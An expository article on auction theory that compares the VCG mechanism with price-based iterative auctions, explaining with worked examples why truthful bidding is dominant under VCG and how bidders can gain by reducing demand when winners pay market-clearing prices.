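# Incentives to bid truthfully in price-based iterative auctions and in the VCG mechanism

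## What do the two kinds of auction ask of bidders?

In an auction, the bids determine who gets what and how much each buyer pays. A seller often has several different items to sell at once, such as radio licences for the regions of a country or landing slots at an airport. The value of an item to a buyer may then depend on which others the buyer gets. For example, a licence for a city may be worth more to a phone company that also has one for the suburbs. Auction theory has two broad ways of handling such a sale.

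The auctioneer can ask each bidder to submit one sealed list of what every combination of items is worth to her, then compute the winners and payments from the lists. Economists call this kind of procedure a direct revelation mechanism, and the best known is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism. In a price-based iterative auction, the auctioneer instead announces prices, asks each bidder only what she would buy at those prices, then adjusts the prices and asks again until the bidders' demands fit the supply. The simplest example is a saleroom auction with a rising price.

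In the VCG mechanism, a bidder can never do better than to report her true values, but she has to work out and report a great deal of information about them. An iterative auction asks her much easier questions, but her answers affect the prices she will pay, so she may have a reason to answer untruthfully.

### Values, bundles and efficiency

The standard model in *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (Parkes, 2006) has one seller, a set of items and a number of bidders. Each bidder has a valuation, which lists how much each bundle, or set of items, is worth to her. The empty bundle is worth nothing, and adding items never makes a bundle worth less. A bidder has 1,023 nonempty bundles to value when there are ten items, and more than a billion when there are thirty.

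Bidders in this model have private values, meaning that what a bundle is worth to a bidder does not depend on anything the other bidders know. This assumption does not fit every sale. Parkes mentions wireless spectrum, where every bidder's value depends partly on the same population figures and technology.

The model also assumes quasi-linear utility, so a bidder's gain is the value of the bundle she receives minus her payment. If she pays 8 for a bundle worth 10 to her, she gains 2. This assumption puts value and money on a single scale and leaves out budget limits, so a bidder can always pay up to what a bundle is worth to her.

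An allocation assigns bundles to bidders so that no item goes to two of them. It is efficient if no other allocation has a higher total value. Payments don't affect efficiency because they only move money from bidders to the seller, so an efficient auction may raise little revenue.

### The VCG payment and why truth pays

In VCG every bidder reports a valuation, which may or may not be her true one. The auctioneer finds the allocation with the highest total reported value, hands out the bundles accordingly, and charges each bidder the loss that her presence causes the others. Write $V(N)$ for the highest total value that the whole set of bidders $N$ can reach, $V(N \setminus i)$ for the highest total when bidder $i$ is absent, and $S_j$ for the bundle that bidder $j$ receives. Then bidder $i$ pays

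$$p_i = V(N \setminus i) - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(S_j).$$

The VCG mechanism charges each bidder the total value the others could have had without her, minus the total value they actually get. To compute all the charges, the auctioneer has to solve the allocation problem once with every bidder and once more for each bidder, leaving that bidder out.

Take two items, A and B, and two bidders. Dana values A at 6, B at 3 and the pair at 8. Eli values A at 4, B at 5 and the pair at 7. The efficient allocation gives A to Dana and B to Eli, for a total of 11. The next best gives both items to Dana, for a total of 8. Without Dana, Eli would get the pair, worth 7 to him, instead of B, worth 5, so Dana pays the difference, 2. Without Eli, Dana would get 8 instead of 6, so Eli also pays 2. Dana's gain is 6 − 2 = 4, which equals 11 − 7, the amount her presence adds to the total. In general, a truthful bidder's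 gain is $V(N) - V(N \setminus i)$, which is never negative.

If Dana reports 4 for A instead of her true value of 6, she still wins A and pays 2, because her payment is calculated from Eli's reported values. If she exaggerates and reports 12 for the pair, she wins both items and pays 7, so she gains 1 instead of the 4 she would have gained by bidding truthfully.

No cleverer lie would help her. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, give a short proof. Fix the reports $\hat{v}_j$ of the other bidders, honest or not, and write $\hat{V}(N \setminus i)$ for the best total those reports allow without bidder $i$. Suppose $i$ sends some report and the auctioneer then chooses the allocation $S$. Her gain is

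$$v_i(S_i) - p_i = \Big[ v_i(S_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} \hat{v}_j(S_j) \Big] - \hat{V}(N \setminus i).$$

The term outside the bracket depends only on other people's reports, so she cannot affect it. The bracket is the total value of the allocation, counted with her true valuation and the others' reported ones. She can influence it only by changing which allocation the auctioneer chooses. If she reports her true valuation, the auctioneer chooses the allocation that maximises this total, so no other report can make it larger.

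The proof holds even if the other bidders lie and the bidder knows nothing about them. Truthful reporting is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for a bidder whatever the others do.

VCG combines the work of three economists on different problems. In 1961 Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, worked out the payment rule for a single item and for several identical ones. Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, studied shared goods, for which each person would like to understate her demand and let the others pay. He proposed a charge with a fixed part that nobody can alter by misstating her own demand. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, considered a company head who relies on messages from division managers. Each manager keeps her own division's profit and also receives what the head expects the other divisions to earn,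 less a constant. She therefore cares about the total, as a bidder does in the bracket above, and has no reason to send false information. The combined mechanism covers items of different kinds and allows a bidder's values to take any pattern across bundles.

### The price loop

Parkes finds that the price-based auctions he surveys differ considerably in their details but share the same structure. In each round the auctioneer announces prices and a provisional allocation and invites bids. The auctioneer then uses the bids to compute a new provisional allocation, adjust the prices, and check whether the auction can stop. de Vries, Schummer and Vohra (2005), in *On Ascending Vickrey Auctions for Heterogeneous Objects*, describe an ascending auction more simply. The auctioneer starts with low prices and looks for an assignment that satisfies every bidder's demand at those prices. If there is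 none, the auctioneer adjusts the prices and tries again.

A bidder's demand set contains the bundles $S$ (often just one) that maximize her utility $v_i(S) - p(S)$ at the current prices $p$. If every nonempty bundle costs more than it is worth to her, the demand set contains only the empty bundle. Straightforward bidding means reporting one's true demand set in every round. Some writers call this sincere bidding, and others call it myopic, because the bidder answers as if the current prices were final and ignores how her answer will affect them. Straightforward bidding is not necessarily a bidder's best strategy.

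A bidder's demand set contains the bundles she likes best at the current prices, and auction designs differ in how much of it she has to report. De Vries and colleagues compare two families of algorithms that underlie most known ascending auctions. In one, she reports the whole set, and the auction is certain to reach an exact solution in a finite number of rounds. In the other, she reports only one bundle from the set, which is easier for her, but reaching an exact solution in a finite number of rounds is no longer certain.

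Prices also vary in complexity. They are linear if each item has a price and a bundle costs the sum of its items' prices, and anonymous if every bidder faces the same prices. If prices are both linear and anonymous, an auction of ten items needs only ten. If the auctioneer instead sets a separate price on every bundle for every bidder, an auction with ten items and five bidders needs 5,115.

Suppose Dana and Eli go through the loop with linear and anonymous prices. At prices of 0, each wants both items. At a price of 1 per item, both still want the pair, because Dana would gain 6 from the pair and 5 from A alone, and Eli would gain 5 from the pair and 4 from B alone. At a price of 2 per item, Dana would gain 4 from either A alone or the pair, and Eli would gain 3 from either B alone or the pair. The auctioneer can now give A to Dana and B to Eli, since each bundle is in that bidder's demand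 set. The auction stops with each paying 2, and neither has stated a value at any point.

The final prices in this example are competitive equilibrium (CE) prices. At CE prices some allocation gives every bidder a bundle that she demands and gives the seller the highest revenue available at those prices. CE prices that are linear and anonymous are called Walrasian. An allocation that goes with CE prices is always efficient, and it takes one line to see why. For any allocation, total value is the sum of the bidders' gains and the seller's revenue, because the payments cancel:

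$$\sum_i v_i(S_i) = \sum_i \big[ v_i(S_i) - p_i(S_i) \big] + \sum_i p_i(S_i).$$

The subscript on $p_i$ allows prices to differ between bidders. At CE prices, the chosen allocation maximizes each bidder's gain and the seller's revenue, so no other allocation gives a larger sum of gains and revenue.

This explains why designers of iterative auctions steer towards CE prices. If bidders answer honestly, an auctioneer who finds CE prices has also found the efficient allocation. Such prices always exist if they can differ by bidder and by bundle, since the auctioneer could charge every bidder exactly her own value for each bundle. Linear CE prices may not exist. *Job Matching, Coalition Formation, and Gross Substitutes* (Kelso and Crawford, 1982) shows that when firms compete for workers, an equilibrium exists if workers are gross substitutes from each firm's point of view. In auctions, the condition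 is that raising the prices of some items never makes a bidder drop an item whose price did not change. A bidder who wants a left shoe only together with the right one violates it, since she drops the left shoe when the right one becomes too expensive.

CE prices and VCG payments are different things even when the amounts are equal. As Lahaie and Lubin (2025) point out in *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming*, a VCG payment is a single charge for the bundle a bidder has won, whereas CE prices cover every bundle she might buy.

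### One item, two procedures, the same payment

With a single item, the two kinds of auction lead to the same result. Suppose the item is worth 10 to Dana, 8 to Eli and 6 to a third bidder, Finn.

In VCG, the three bidders report values of 10, 8 and 6, and Dana wins. She pays the total value the others would get without her, which is 8 because Eli would win, minus the 0 they get when she wins. Her payment is therefore 8 − 0 = 8. For one item, VCG is the same as Vickrey's second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

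In the rising-price (English) auction, each bidder who bids straightforwardly stays in as long as the price is below her value. Finn drops out at 6 and Eli at 8, so Dana buys the item for 8. Vickrey assumes for simplicity that the price moves continuously. With bid steps of 1 or 2, she might pay slightly more. Any price from 8 to 10 is a CE price here, and the auction stops at the lowest. The auctioneer never learns that Dana would have gone to 10, as Gao and Tang (2025) note when comparing the two formats in *Private From Whom?*.

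In this case, Vickrey's argument for honest bidding is that bidding below one's value cannot lower the price one pays, because a competitor's bid sets that price, but it can lose an item that would have been profitable to win. Bidding above one's value adds only wins at a loss. The same reasoning applies to when Dana should leave an English auction.

By contrast, in a sealed auction where the winner pays her own bid, a bidder who bids her full value gains nothing even if she wins. She has to bid less than her value, and how much less depends on her rivals. In the simplest case Vickrey works out, where all values are drawn evenly from the same range starting at zero, a bidder should bid two thirds of her value against two rivals and nine tenths against nine. The calculation gets much harder if the rivals differ from one another. One of the main advantages Vickrey saw in the second-price rule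 is that bidders don't need to study their competition in this way.

De Vries and colleagues observe that the price of 8 is both the lowest price at which the market clears, with only one bidder still wanting the item, and the value that the other bidders lose because Dana wins. Market-clearing prices and VCG payments generally differ once a bidder can win more than one item, so a designer extending the English auction to many items has to choose which to preserve. The two happened to be equal in the example of Dana and Eli with items A and B.

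### The revelation principle and what it leaves out

Even a well-designed iterative auction cannot give bidders stronger reasons to be honest than the best sealed procedure can. This follows from a general result called the revelation principle. According to *A Revelation Principle* (1993), several economists discovered it more or less independently during the 1970s.

For any equilibrium of an iterative auction, meaning a set of strategies from which no bidder gains by departing on her own, there is a direct auction with the same winners and payments. In the direct auction, each bidder reports her valuation once, and reporting it truthfully is an equilibrium. Such an auction can be built by giving each bidder a clerk. She tells the clerk her valuation, and the clerk plays her equilibrium strategy for that valuation in the iterative auction. If she lies, the clerk plays her strategy for some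 other valuation. She could have played that strategy herself in the original auction and would not have gained by it, so she does not gain by lying to the clerk.

The version with clerks can give bidders a stronger guarantee than the live auction. Designers of iterative auctions usually aim for an ex post equilibrium, meaning strategies from which no bidder gains by deviating, whatever the valuations are, as long as the others follow theirs. If straightforward bidding is such an equilibrium, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy in the version with clerks, because the other bidders' clerks can only bid straightforwardly for some valuation, true or false. In the live auction, rivals can bid in other ways. Lahaie and Lubin note that a bidder's answers over several rounds may fit no valuation unless the auctioneer adds rules to prevent it.

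The designer has little freedom over the payments either. Ausubel and Milgrom prove that VCG is the only direct mechanism in which truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, the outcome is always efficient, and losing bidders neither pay nor receive anything. The theorem requires a sufficiently rich set of possible valuations, including one in which every bundle is worth nothing. If straightforward bidding is an ex post equilibrium of an iterative auction, and the auction is efficient and losers neither pay nor receive anything, then the corresponding direct mechanism has all three properties. The iterative auction must therefore end in the VCG payments.

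The revelation principle concerns only incentives and outcomes. It assumes that bidders already know their valuations, that they can send a billion numbers without effort, and that the auctioneer can process them. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes more generally that the truthful direct mechanism need not be simple, fast or computable. *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) raised the objection about computation two decades earlier. In an auction where the winner pays her own bid, the clerk also has to know how much to shade, which depends on what the bidders believe about each other. Such an auction therefore has many direct counterparts, one for each set of beliefs, as *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (2026) explains. This problem does not arise with straightforward bidding, which depends only on a bidder's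 own values and the prices in front of her.

The case for running an auction in rounds must therefore rest on what the principle leaves out. Parkes puts most weight on the effort of valuation. To value a set of landing slots, an airline has to solve scheduling, marketing and pricing problems for that set, and then do the same for the next one. With prices to look at, it can see which sets to ignore. Bidders also send less information when they name the bundles they want instead of pricing all of them. Privacy matters too, as Gao and Tang describe, to firms whose bids would show competitors how good their technology is or weaken their position in later negotiations. And an iterative auction may be easier to take part in and to trust. Many people know the English auction but have never heard of its sealed second-price equivalent, as de Vries and colleagues remark, and Parkes reports that the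 Federal Communications Commission, which sells spectrum licences in the United States, especially wanted bidders to be able to check the result.

Despite these advantages, every round also gives bidders an opportunity to manipulate the auction. Among the auctions Parkes surveys, straightforward bidding is an ex post equilibrium in those that end in the VCG outcome. In the others, he expects demand reduction, in which bidders ask for less than they want so that the auction ends at lower prices.

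## Why can a bidder gain by understating demand when everyone pays the market-clearing price?

A bidder can gain by understating demand even with only two bidders and two identical units. Suppose Gina values a first unit at 10 and a second at 9, while Hugo wants only one unit, which is worth 8 to him. The auctioneer raises a single price per unit from zero, asks both how many units they want, and stops as soon as they want no more than two in total. The winners pay the final price for each unit.

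If both bid straightforwardly, Gina asks for two units and Hugo for one until the price reaches 8 and Hugo drops out. Gina wins both units at 8 each and gains 19 − 16 = 3. If she asks for one unit from the start, the auction stops at once at a price of zero, she and Hugo get one unit each, and she gains 10.

Under VCG, Gina has no incentive to understate her demand. Without her, Hugo would get a unit worth 8 to him, so she pays a total of 8 for the two units and gains 11. If she asked for only one unit, she would gain 10.

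The second unit is worth 9 to Gina in either auction. In VCG it costs her 8, the value Hugo loses by not getting it. In the rising-price auction it costs her 16, because she pays 8 for the second unit and competing for it also raises the price of the first from 0 to 8. If she bids for only one unit, Hugo gets the other even though it is worth more to her, total value falls from 19 to 18, and the seller collects nothing.

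Holding back is risky, though. If Hugo's value is $h$, she gains $19 - 2h$ by bidding straightforwardly, so asking for one unit from the start is better only if $h$ is above 4.5. If Hugo had valued his unit at 2, she could have bought both units for 4 and gained 15.

### Two different items

Lavi and Oren, in *Side-Communication Yields Efficiency of Ascending Auctions*, give an example in which a bidder pays less for the same item by understating her demand. Ivan values item a at 10, item b at 4 and the pair at 12. Jana values a at 10, b at 5 and the pair at 14. Each item has its own price, and the auctioneer raises the price of any item that both bidders insist on. With straightforward bidding, the auction runs as follows.

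| Price of a | Price of b | Ivan asks for | Jana asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | a and b | a and b |
| 2 to 8 | 2 | a | a and b |
| 8 to 9 | 2 to 3 | a or b, whichever is better value | a and b |
| 9 | 3 | a | b |

Ivan drops b at a price of 2 because b adds 2 to what a is worth to him. When the price of a reaches 8, he would gain 2 from either item alone. He then switches items whenever the price of the one he is bidding on rises a little, so the two prices climb together. Jana drops a at 9 because a adds 9 to what b is worth to her. Ivan gets a for 9 and Jana gets b for 3.

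VCG would assign the items the same way. Without Ivan, Jana would get both items, which she values at 14, instead of just b, which she values at 5, so Ivan pays 9. Without Jana, Ivan would get a value of 12 instead of 10, so Jana pays 2. The rising-price auction charges Jana 1 more than VCG does.

Jana can avoid the extra charge by dropping *a* when the prices reach (8, 2). Ivan is then willing to take *a*, the auction stops, and Jana gets *b* for 2. She gains 3 instead of 2.

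Jana's own demand for a makes b more expensive. Her bidding raises the price of a to 9, and at that price Ivan would rather have b unless b costs at least 3. VCG leaves out this indirect effect and charges her only the value b would add to Ivan's holding.

At prices (8, 2), Jana can't know that dropping a is the right move, because Ivan would have bid the same way up to that point if he valued a at 8.25, b at 2.25 and the pair at 10.25. In that case he would leave the auction at prices (8.25, 2.25), and Jana would win both items for 10.50 and gain 3.50. If she had dropped a, she would have gained only 3.

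Lavi and Oren prove that, with two substitutable items, straightforward bidding leads to payments different from VCG's only when exactly two bidders are still active, one wants both items, and the other keeps switching between them.

### Whose bids set the price

A bidder's own demand helps determine the market-clearing price, so she can sometimes lower the price she pays by asking for less. In VCG, the other bidders' reports determine what she pays for any given bundle, so she cannot lower that payment by understating her demand.

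In *The English Auction with Differentiated Commodities*, Gul and Stacchetti (2000) prove that if valuations satisfy gross substitutes and bidders bid straightforwardly, an auction that starts prices at zero and raises them only where there is excess demand ends at the lowest Walrasian (market-clearing) prices. In a companion paper, they show that even at these prices a bidder never pays less than she would under VCG, and she can pay much more.

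In a Walrasian equilibrium, a bidder pays at least the VCG payment for the bundle she buys. To prove this, let $M$ be the set of all items, and let $W_{-i}(T)$ be the highest total value that the bidders other than $i$ could get from a set of items $T$. The VCG payment for a bundle $S$ is then $W_{-i}(M) - W_{-i}(M \setminus S)$. Suppose bidder $i$ buys $S$ in a Walrasian equilibrium, and replace her with a bidder who values each item in $S$ at exactly its price and all other items at zero. The new bidder is willing to buy $S$ at these prices, so the equilibrium still holds and the allocation is efficient. Its total value is $p(S) + W_{-i}(M \setminus S)$, which can't be less than $W_{-i}(M)$, since the others could have taken everything. Therefore $p(S)$ is at least the VCG payment.

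One of their examples has three identical units and two bidders, each of whom values one unit at 10, two at 18 and three at 20. The only clearing price is 8, so the bidder who wins one unit pays 8 and the bidder who wins two pays 16. In VCG they pay 2 and 10, so the seller collects 12 instead of 24.

### Why an efficient auction has to charge VCG payments

Bidders might follow a more sophisticated strategy than straightforward bidding, one that makes the auction efficient and leaves nobody regretting her bids. Ausubel and Milgrom's theorem implies that any such equilibrium must still end in the VCG payments. The reason is easiest to see in the corresponding direct mechanism, where truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

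When the other bidders' reports are fixed, any two reports that win bidder $i$ the same bundle must also cost her the same, or she would always send the cheaper one. So she faces a price list $t(S)$, with one price per bundle, that her own report cannot change.

Since truth is her best report, she must receive the bundle that maximizes $v_i(S) - t(S)$. Since the outcome is efficient, she must also receive the bundle that maximizes $v_i(S) + W_{-i}(M \setminus S)$. If she could have any of a rich enough range of valuations, the two rules agree every time only if $t(S)$ equals a constant minus $W_{-i}(M \setminus S)$. A bidder who wins nothing pays nothing, so the constant is $W_{-i}(M)$ and

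$$t(S) = W_{-i}(M) - W_{-i}(M \setminus S),$$

which is the VCG payment.

Gina's auction shows how any price list other than VCG's can misallocate units. Against Hugo, VCG charges her 0 for one unit and 8 for two. If the auctioneer charged 8.50 for two, a bidder who valued the second unit at 8.20 would turn it down, even though it is worth more to her than to Hugo. At 7.50, a bidder who valued it at 7.80 would buy it, even though it is worth more to Hugo.

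In the plain rising-price auction, a bidder pays the final prices of the items she wins. An efficient ex post equilibrium would therefore need strategies under which the prices always stop at the VCG payments. Lavi and Oren prove that no such strategies exist, even with two bidders and two items that are substitutes.

They first show that, in any such equilibrium, a bidder who strictly prefers the pair at the current prices must ask for both items. Suppose she asked only for a. She might be facing a rival who values each item slightly above its price, but at less than it adds to her bundle. Efficiency would give her both items and leave him with nothing. He could copy the early bids of the kind of rival against whom she drops b, then ask for b alone when she drops it. The auction would stop and he would win b at a profit, so the strategies would not be an equilibrium.

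Suppose a small bidder values a, b or the pair at 4, and a large bidder values a at 10, b at 11 and the pair at 12. The efficient allocation gives a to the small bidder, who pays 1 under VCG, and b to the large bidder, who pays 0. To match these payments, the auction must never raise the price of b. The large bidder has to ask for both items at the start, so the small bidder has to ask for a alone to avoid competing for b.

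If the large bidder instead values a at 11 and b at 10, the roles of a and b are reversed, and the small bidder has to ask for b alone. But she has the same valuation in both cases, and when the auction opens she cannot tell which rival she faces. Her first request must therefore be the same in both cases, so in one of them the auction ends at the wrong payments.

Gul and Stacchetti's earlier impossibility result needs three bidders and four items, but it covers a wider class of ascending auctions. Lavi and Oren also find that an efficient equilibrium reappears if the bidders can exchange a single message when one of them starts switching between the items.

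### What bidders do in equilibrium

If every bidder reasons as Gina does, the result can be very bad for the seller. Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014), in *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions*, study sealed auctions in which bidders submit a bid for each unit, the highest bids win, and winners pay the highest losing bid for each unit. In their simplest example, two bidders compete for two units. Each bidder values the second unit as much as the first. Her value per unit is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and only she knows it.

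In one equilibrium, each bidder bids her true value for one unit and zero for the other. Each wins a unit and pays nothing. To see why neither wants to bid more, suppose a bidder with value $v$ raises her second bid $b$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. She becomes slightly more likely to win a second unit, which is worth $v - b$ to her at that price. But whenever her rival's value is above $b$, her second bid loses and sets the price of her first unit, which then costs $\varepsilon$ more. Her expected gain changes by

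$$\left[ \frac{v-b}{100} - \left(1 - \frac{b}{100}\right) \right]\varepsilon = \frac{v-100}{100}\,\varepsilon .$$

This is negative for every $v$ below 100, so she should make her second bid as low as she can.

An efficient allocation would give both units to the bidder who values them more, but in this equilibrium the bidders always split them. Expected total value is therefore 100 instead of 133.33, and revenue is zero instead of an expected 66.67.

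The same auction also has an equilibrium in which both bidders bid their true value for both units, so theory alone does not imply that revenue will collapse. However, truthful bidding is an equilibrium only if the second unit is worth exactly as much as the first. If it is worth even slightly less, the zero-revenue outcome is the only symmetric equilibrium in which bids vary smoothly with values and never fall as values rise.

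Ausubel and colleagues then consider any number of bidders, each with a constant value per unit up to some maximum quantity. They prove that an efficient equilibrium exists only if every bidder has the same maximum, the supply is an exact multiple of that maximum, and what bidders infer from winning satisfies a symmetry condition. Suppose four bidders can each use up to 40% of the supply. If they bid truthfully, the top two take 80% and the third gets the remaining 20%. The third bidder's losing bid for the rest of her 40% then sets the price of the part she wins, so she has a reason to lower it. If each could use 50%, the top two would take everything, and the third bidder would still set the price but win nothing, so she would have no reason to lower her bid.

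They also work out how much bidders shade, meaning how far they bid below their true value, when the value of each extra unit falls steadily. Suppose there are $I$ identical bidders, at least three, who know one another's values but not the exact supply, and the value of an extra unit falls by $\rho$ for each unit a bidder already has. In the equilibrium where bids fall in a straight line with quantity, the shading at quantity $q$ is

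$$\frac{\rho q}{I-2}.$$

The gap between a bidder's true value and its bid starts at zero and grows with quantity. With three bidders, bids fall twice as fast as true values as quantity increases. With twelve bidders, the gap at each quantity is a tenth as large as with three.

Identical bidders shade equally, so in this example the seller loses revenue but the allocation is still efficient. If bidders differ, larger winners shade more and sometimes lose units to smaller bidders who value them less.

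These theorems are about sealed bids, but Ausubel and colleagues argue that most of them can be adapted to auctions in which identical items end up selling at the same price. They expect demand reduction to be stronger in simultaneous ascending auctions, where bidders can use their early bids to propose a division of the items. In the experiments they cite, people reduced demand when the winners all paid one price.

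### Does a large market solve the problem?

The same difficulty arises in the theory of markets. *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future* (Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2018) describes a 1972 result by Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the theory of mechanism design. He considered economies in which a finite number of people trade goods they already own, and proved that no procedure can both make honesty a dominant strategy and guarantee an efficient outcome that leaves nobody worse off than before trading.

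Trading at market-clearing prices is efficient and harms nobody if people report their demands honestly, so by Hurwicz's result it must sometimes reward dishonesty. In a finite economy, treating prices as given is therefore not always in a person's own interest. VCG does not contradict Hurwicz's result, because an auction has a seller whose values are taken as known and who keeps whatever the bidders pay.

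The standard reply is that one person has little effect on prices in a large market. Roberts and Postlewaite analyzed this idea in 1976 in a game where each person announces a demand function and prices are set to clear the market given those announcements. According to Postlewaite and Schmeidler, people in large economies usually gain little by misstating their demand, whatever the others do. *Ordinal Efficiency, Fairness, and Incentives* lists later work that established similar results for market-clearing prices in large exchange economies.

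Gul and Stacchetti consider a sale of $m$ different items with no complementarities, replicated so that there are $k$ copies of every item and of every bidder. They show that if $k$ is at least $m+1$, each bidder's VCG payment exactly equals the cost of her bundle at the lowest Walrasian prices.

The proof uses the fact that the lowest clearing price of an item equals the value that one extra unit of it would add to the economy. When a bidder leaves, the others can divide her items among themselves. She had at most $m$ items, so with $m+1$ copies of the economy, each item can go to a different copy, where it adds exactly its price. The others therefore gain exactly the price of her bundle when she leaves.

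Sometimes far fewer copies are enough. In the example with three identical units, doubling the bidders and units gives four bidders and six units, and the clearing price is still 8. If a bidder with one unit leaves, another bidder gets a second unit, worth 8 to her. If a bidder with two units leaves, two others each get one more unit, worth 8 to each of them. So the VCG payments are 8 for one unit and 16 for two, the same as at the clearing price.

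Gul and Stacchetti's 2000 paper shows that, for any gross-substitutes valuations where the lowest Walrasian prices equal the VCG payments, reporting demand truthfully is an equilibrium of their ascending auction. In that case, no bidder can gain by understating demand if the others bid truthfully.

*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2016) turns the argument from market size into a general test for market designs. A mechanism passes if truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for someone who regards its prices as unaffected by her own report. The test is weaker than VCG's guarantee because it considers only the limit of a large market and requires truthful reporting to be best on average over the others' possible reports, not in every case.

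When everyone pays the clearing price, a bidder who takes prices as given does best by asking for what she likes most at those prices. This does not hold when winners pay their own bids, since a bidder who knew the lowest winning bid would want to bid just that. Ausubel and colleagues find the same contrast in their model where each additional unit is worth less to a bidder. As the number of bidders grows, shading disappears in the uniform-price auction but persists when winners pay their bids.

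Postlewaite and Schmeidler point out that when people play a game of announcing their demands, the equilibrium outcome can be far from the honest one, even in large economies where each person usually gains little by misstating their demand, because many small misstatements can add up.

Not every auction is close to its large-market limit. For a sale of ten different licences, Gul and Stacchetti's theorem guarantees equality only with eleven copies of each licence and eleven of each bidder. A regulator selling regional spectrum may have one or two licences per region and a handful of phone companies that can use them. *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014) reports that adding bidders or units significantly lowers demand reduction, but spectrum sellers often cannot add many of either.

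An auction with many participants can still have some large bidders. Ausubel and colleagues note that the top five bidders in US Treasury auctions typically buy nearly half of an issue, and that electricity and spectrum markets are even more concentrated.

PageNet, a large bidder in a US auction of nationwide paging licences, cut its demand from three large licences to two in round 11, even though the third was still worth more to it than the price. It did so because it expected that continuing to bid for three would make all of them too expensive.

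In Germany's auction of mobile licences in August 2000, Deutsche Telekom could probably have ended the bidding soon after round 127 by asking for two blocks of spectrum instead of three. It kept bidding for three for about 40 more rounds, ended up with two anyway, and paid about $2 billion extra. Three months later Austria held an auction with nearly the same rules and bidders. All but one of the bidders cut their demand at the first opportunity, and the auction ended after 14 rounds at prices only 15% above the low starting prices.

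## When does a single rising price per item lead to VCG payments, and when can it not?

A single rising price per item leads to the VCG payments when each bidder wants at most one item. Such a bidder has no second item to give up, so she cannot lower her price the way Gina and Jana did. *Elicitation of Honest Preferences for the Assignment of Individuals to Positions* (Leonard, 1983) showed that in this case the VCG payments are the lowest Walrasian prices. *Multi-Item Auctions* (Demange, Gale and Sotomayor, 1986) described a rising-price auction that ends at those prices.

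### One item per bidder

In their auction, each bidder reports her whole demand set in every round. A set of items is overdemanded if the bidders who want nothing outside it outnumber the items in it. The auctioneer finds an overdemanded set that contains no smaller overdemanded set and raises the price of each item in it by one step. The auction stops when no overdemanded set is left, and each bidder gets something from her demand set.

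Suppose Kate, Liam and Mona each want one of two flats, A and B. Kate values A at 9 and B at 4, Liam values them at 7 and 5, and Mona at 3 and 4. The price step is 1.

| Price of A | Price of B | Kate wants | Liam wants | Mona wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | A | A | B |
| 2 to 5 | 0 to 3 | A | A or B | B |
| 6 | 4 | A | A or B | B or nothing |

At first both Kate and Liam want only A, so the auctioneer raises the price of A alone. Once A costs 2, Liam likes B just as much. Neither flat is overdemanded by itself any more, but three bidders each want one of the two flats, so the auctioneer raises both prices together. At prices of 6 and 4, Mona is content to leave with nothing. Kate gets A for 6 and Liam gets B for 4.

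VCG charges the same amounts. Without Kate, Liam would get A and Mona would get B, for a total value of 11 instead of Liam's 5, so Kate pays 6. Without Liam, Kate and Mona would get a total of 13 instead of Kate's 9, so Liam pays 4.

The amounts agree because a chain of indifferent bidders connects the two flats. At the final prices, Mona doesn't mind whether she gets B or nothing, and Liam doesn't mind whether he gets A or B. If Kate left, Liam would move to A and Mona would take B. Liam's value would rise by 2, the difference between the two prices, and Mona's by 4, the price of B. Together they would gain 6, the price of A.

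Zhou and Serizawa (2023) explain in *Multi-object auction design beyond quasi-linearity* that such a chain exists for every item with a positive price at the lowest Walrasian prices. It starts with a bidder who gets nothing or a free item. If no chain reached some group of items, the auctioneer could lower all of those items' prices slightly without attracting anyone new, so the original prices would not have been the lowest.

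When a bidder leaves, each remaining bidder in the chain takes the item of the bidder ahead of her. Each is indifferent between her old and new items at the current prices, so her value rises by the difference in price. These differences add up to the price of the departing bidder's item, so the departing bidder's VCG payment is at least that price. A bidder never pays less at Walrasian prices than under VCG, so the price and the VCG payment are equal.

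Demange and colleagues did not study whether bidders would answer honestly, but Gul and Stacchetti point out that Leonard's result settles this, because the auction produces the outcome of a mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy.

### Coarse price steps and large payments

The auction of Demange and colleagues needs every value to be a whole number of price steps. Zhou and Serizawa show that it can fail badly otherwise. Suppose only Kate and Liam bid, again with a step of 1, but Kate now values A at 10.1 and B at 10.5, and Liam values them at 10.2 and 10.8. The lowest Walrasian prices are 0 for A and 0.4 for B, with Kate taking A and Liam taking B.

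Both bidders want B at the start, so its price goes to 1. Both then want A, so its price goes to 1, and both want B again. The prices climb in turn until each flat costs 11 and nobody wants either. Both flats go unsold, although together they are worth 20.9 to the two bidders. Liam could have avoided this by asking for A in the first round, since he would have got it for free.

A step of 0.1 would work here. For any list of fractional values, some step works, but the auctioneer would have to know the values to choose it. Zhou and Serizawa also give an example with three bidders and three items, where the values include irrational numbers and every step leads to prices that are far too high.

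*Multi-Item Auctions* also describes an approximate design that works for any values. Bidders without an item take turns. On each turn, a bidder can claim an unclaimed item at its starting price, take an item from its holder by bidding one step more, or drop out. Each final price differs from the lowest Walrasian price by at most the step times the smaller of the number of items and the number of bidders. In the example, if Kate goes first, she claims B for nothing. Liam prefers A for nothing to B for 1, so he claims A, and the auction ends with a total value of 20.7, which is 0.2 below the maximum. Zhou and Serizawa note that the American spectrum auctions resemble a version of this design for bidders who want several items.

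This bound depends on quasi-linear utility, in which a bidder's value for an item does not change with the amount she pays. That assumption is doubtful when payments are very large, as in Britain's 2000 sale of five mobile licences, which raised the equivalent of 2.5% of the country's gross national product.

The working-paper version, *Multi-object Auction Design Beyond Quasi-linearity* (2021), gives an example in which, with one choice of numbers, Kate values A at 1,000 and B at 3,000, Mona values A at 0.5 and B at 0.6, and the step is 1. Liam's utility is not quasi-linear. He prefers A for nothing to B for 1, but he is indifferent between A for 0.5 and B for 2,000.

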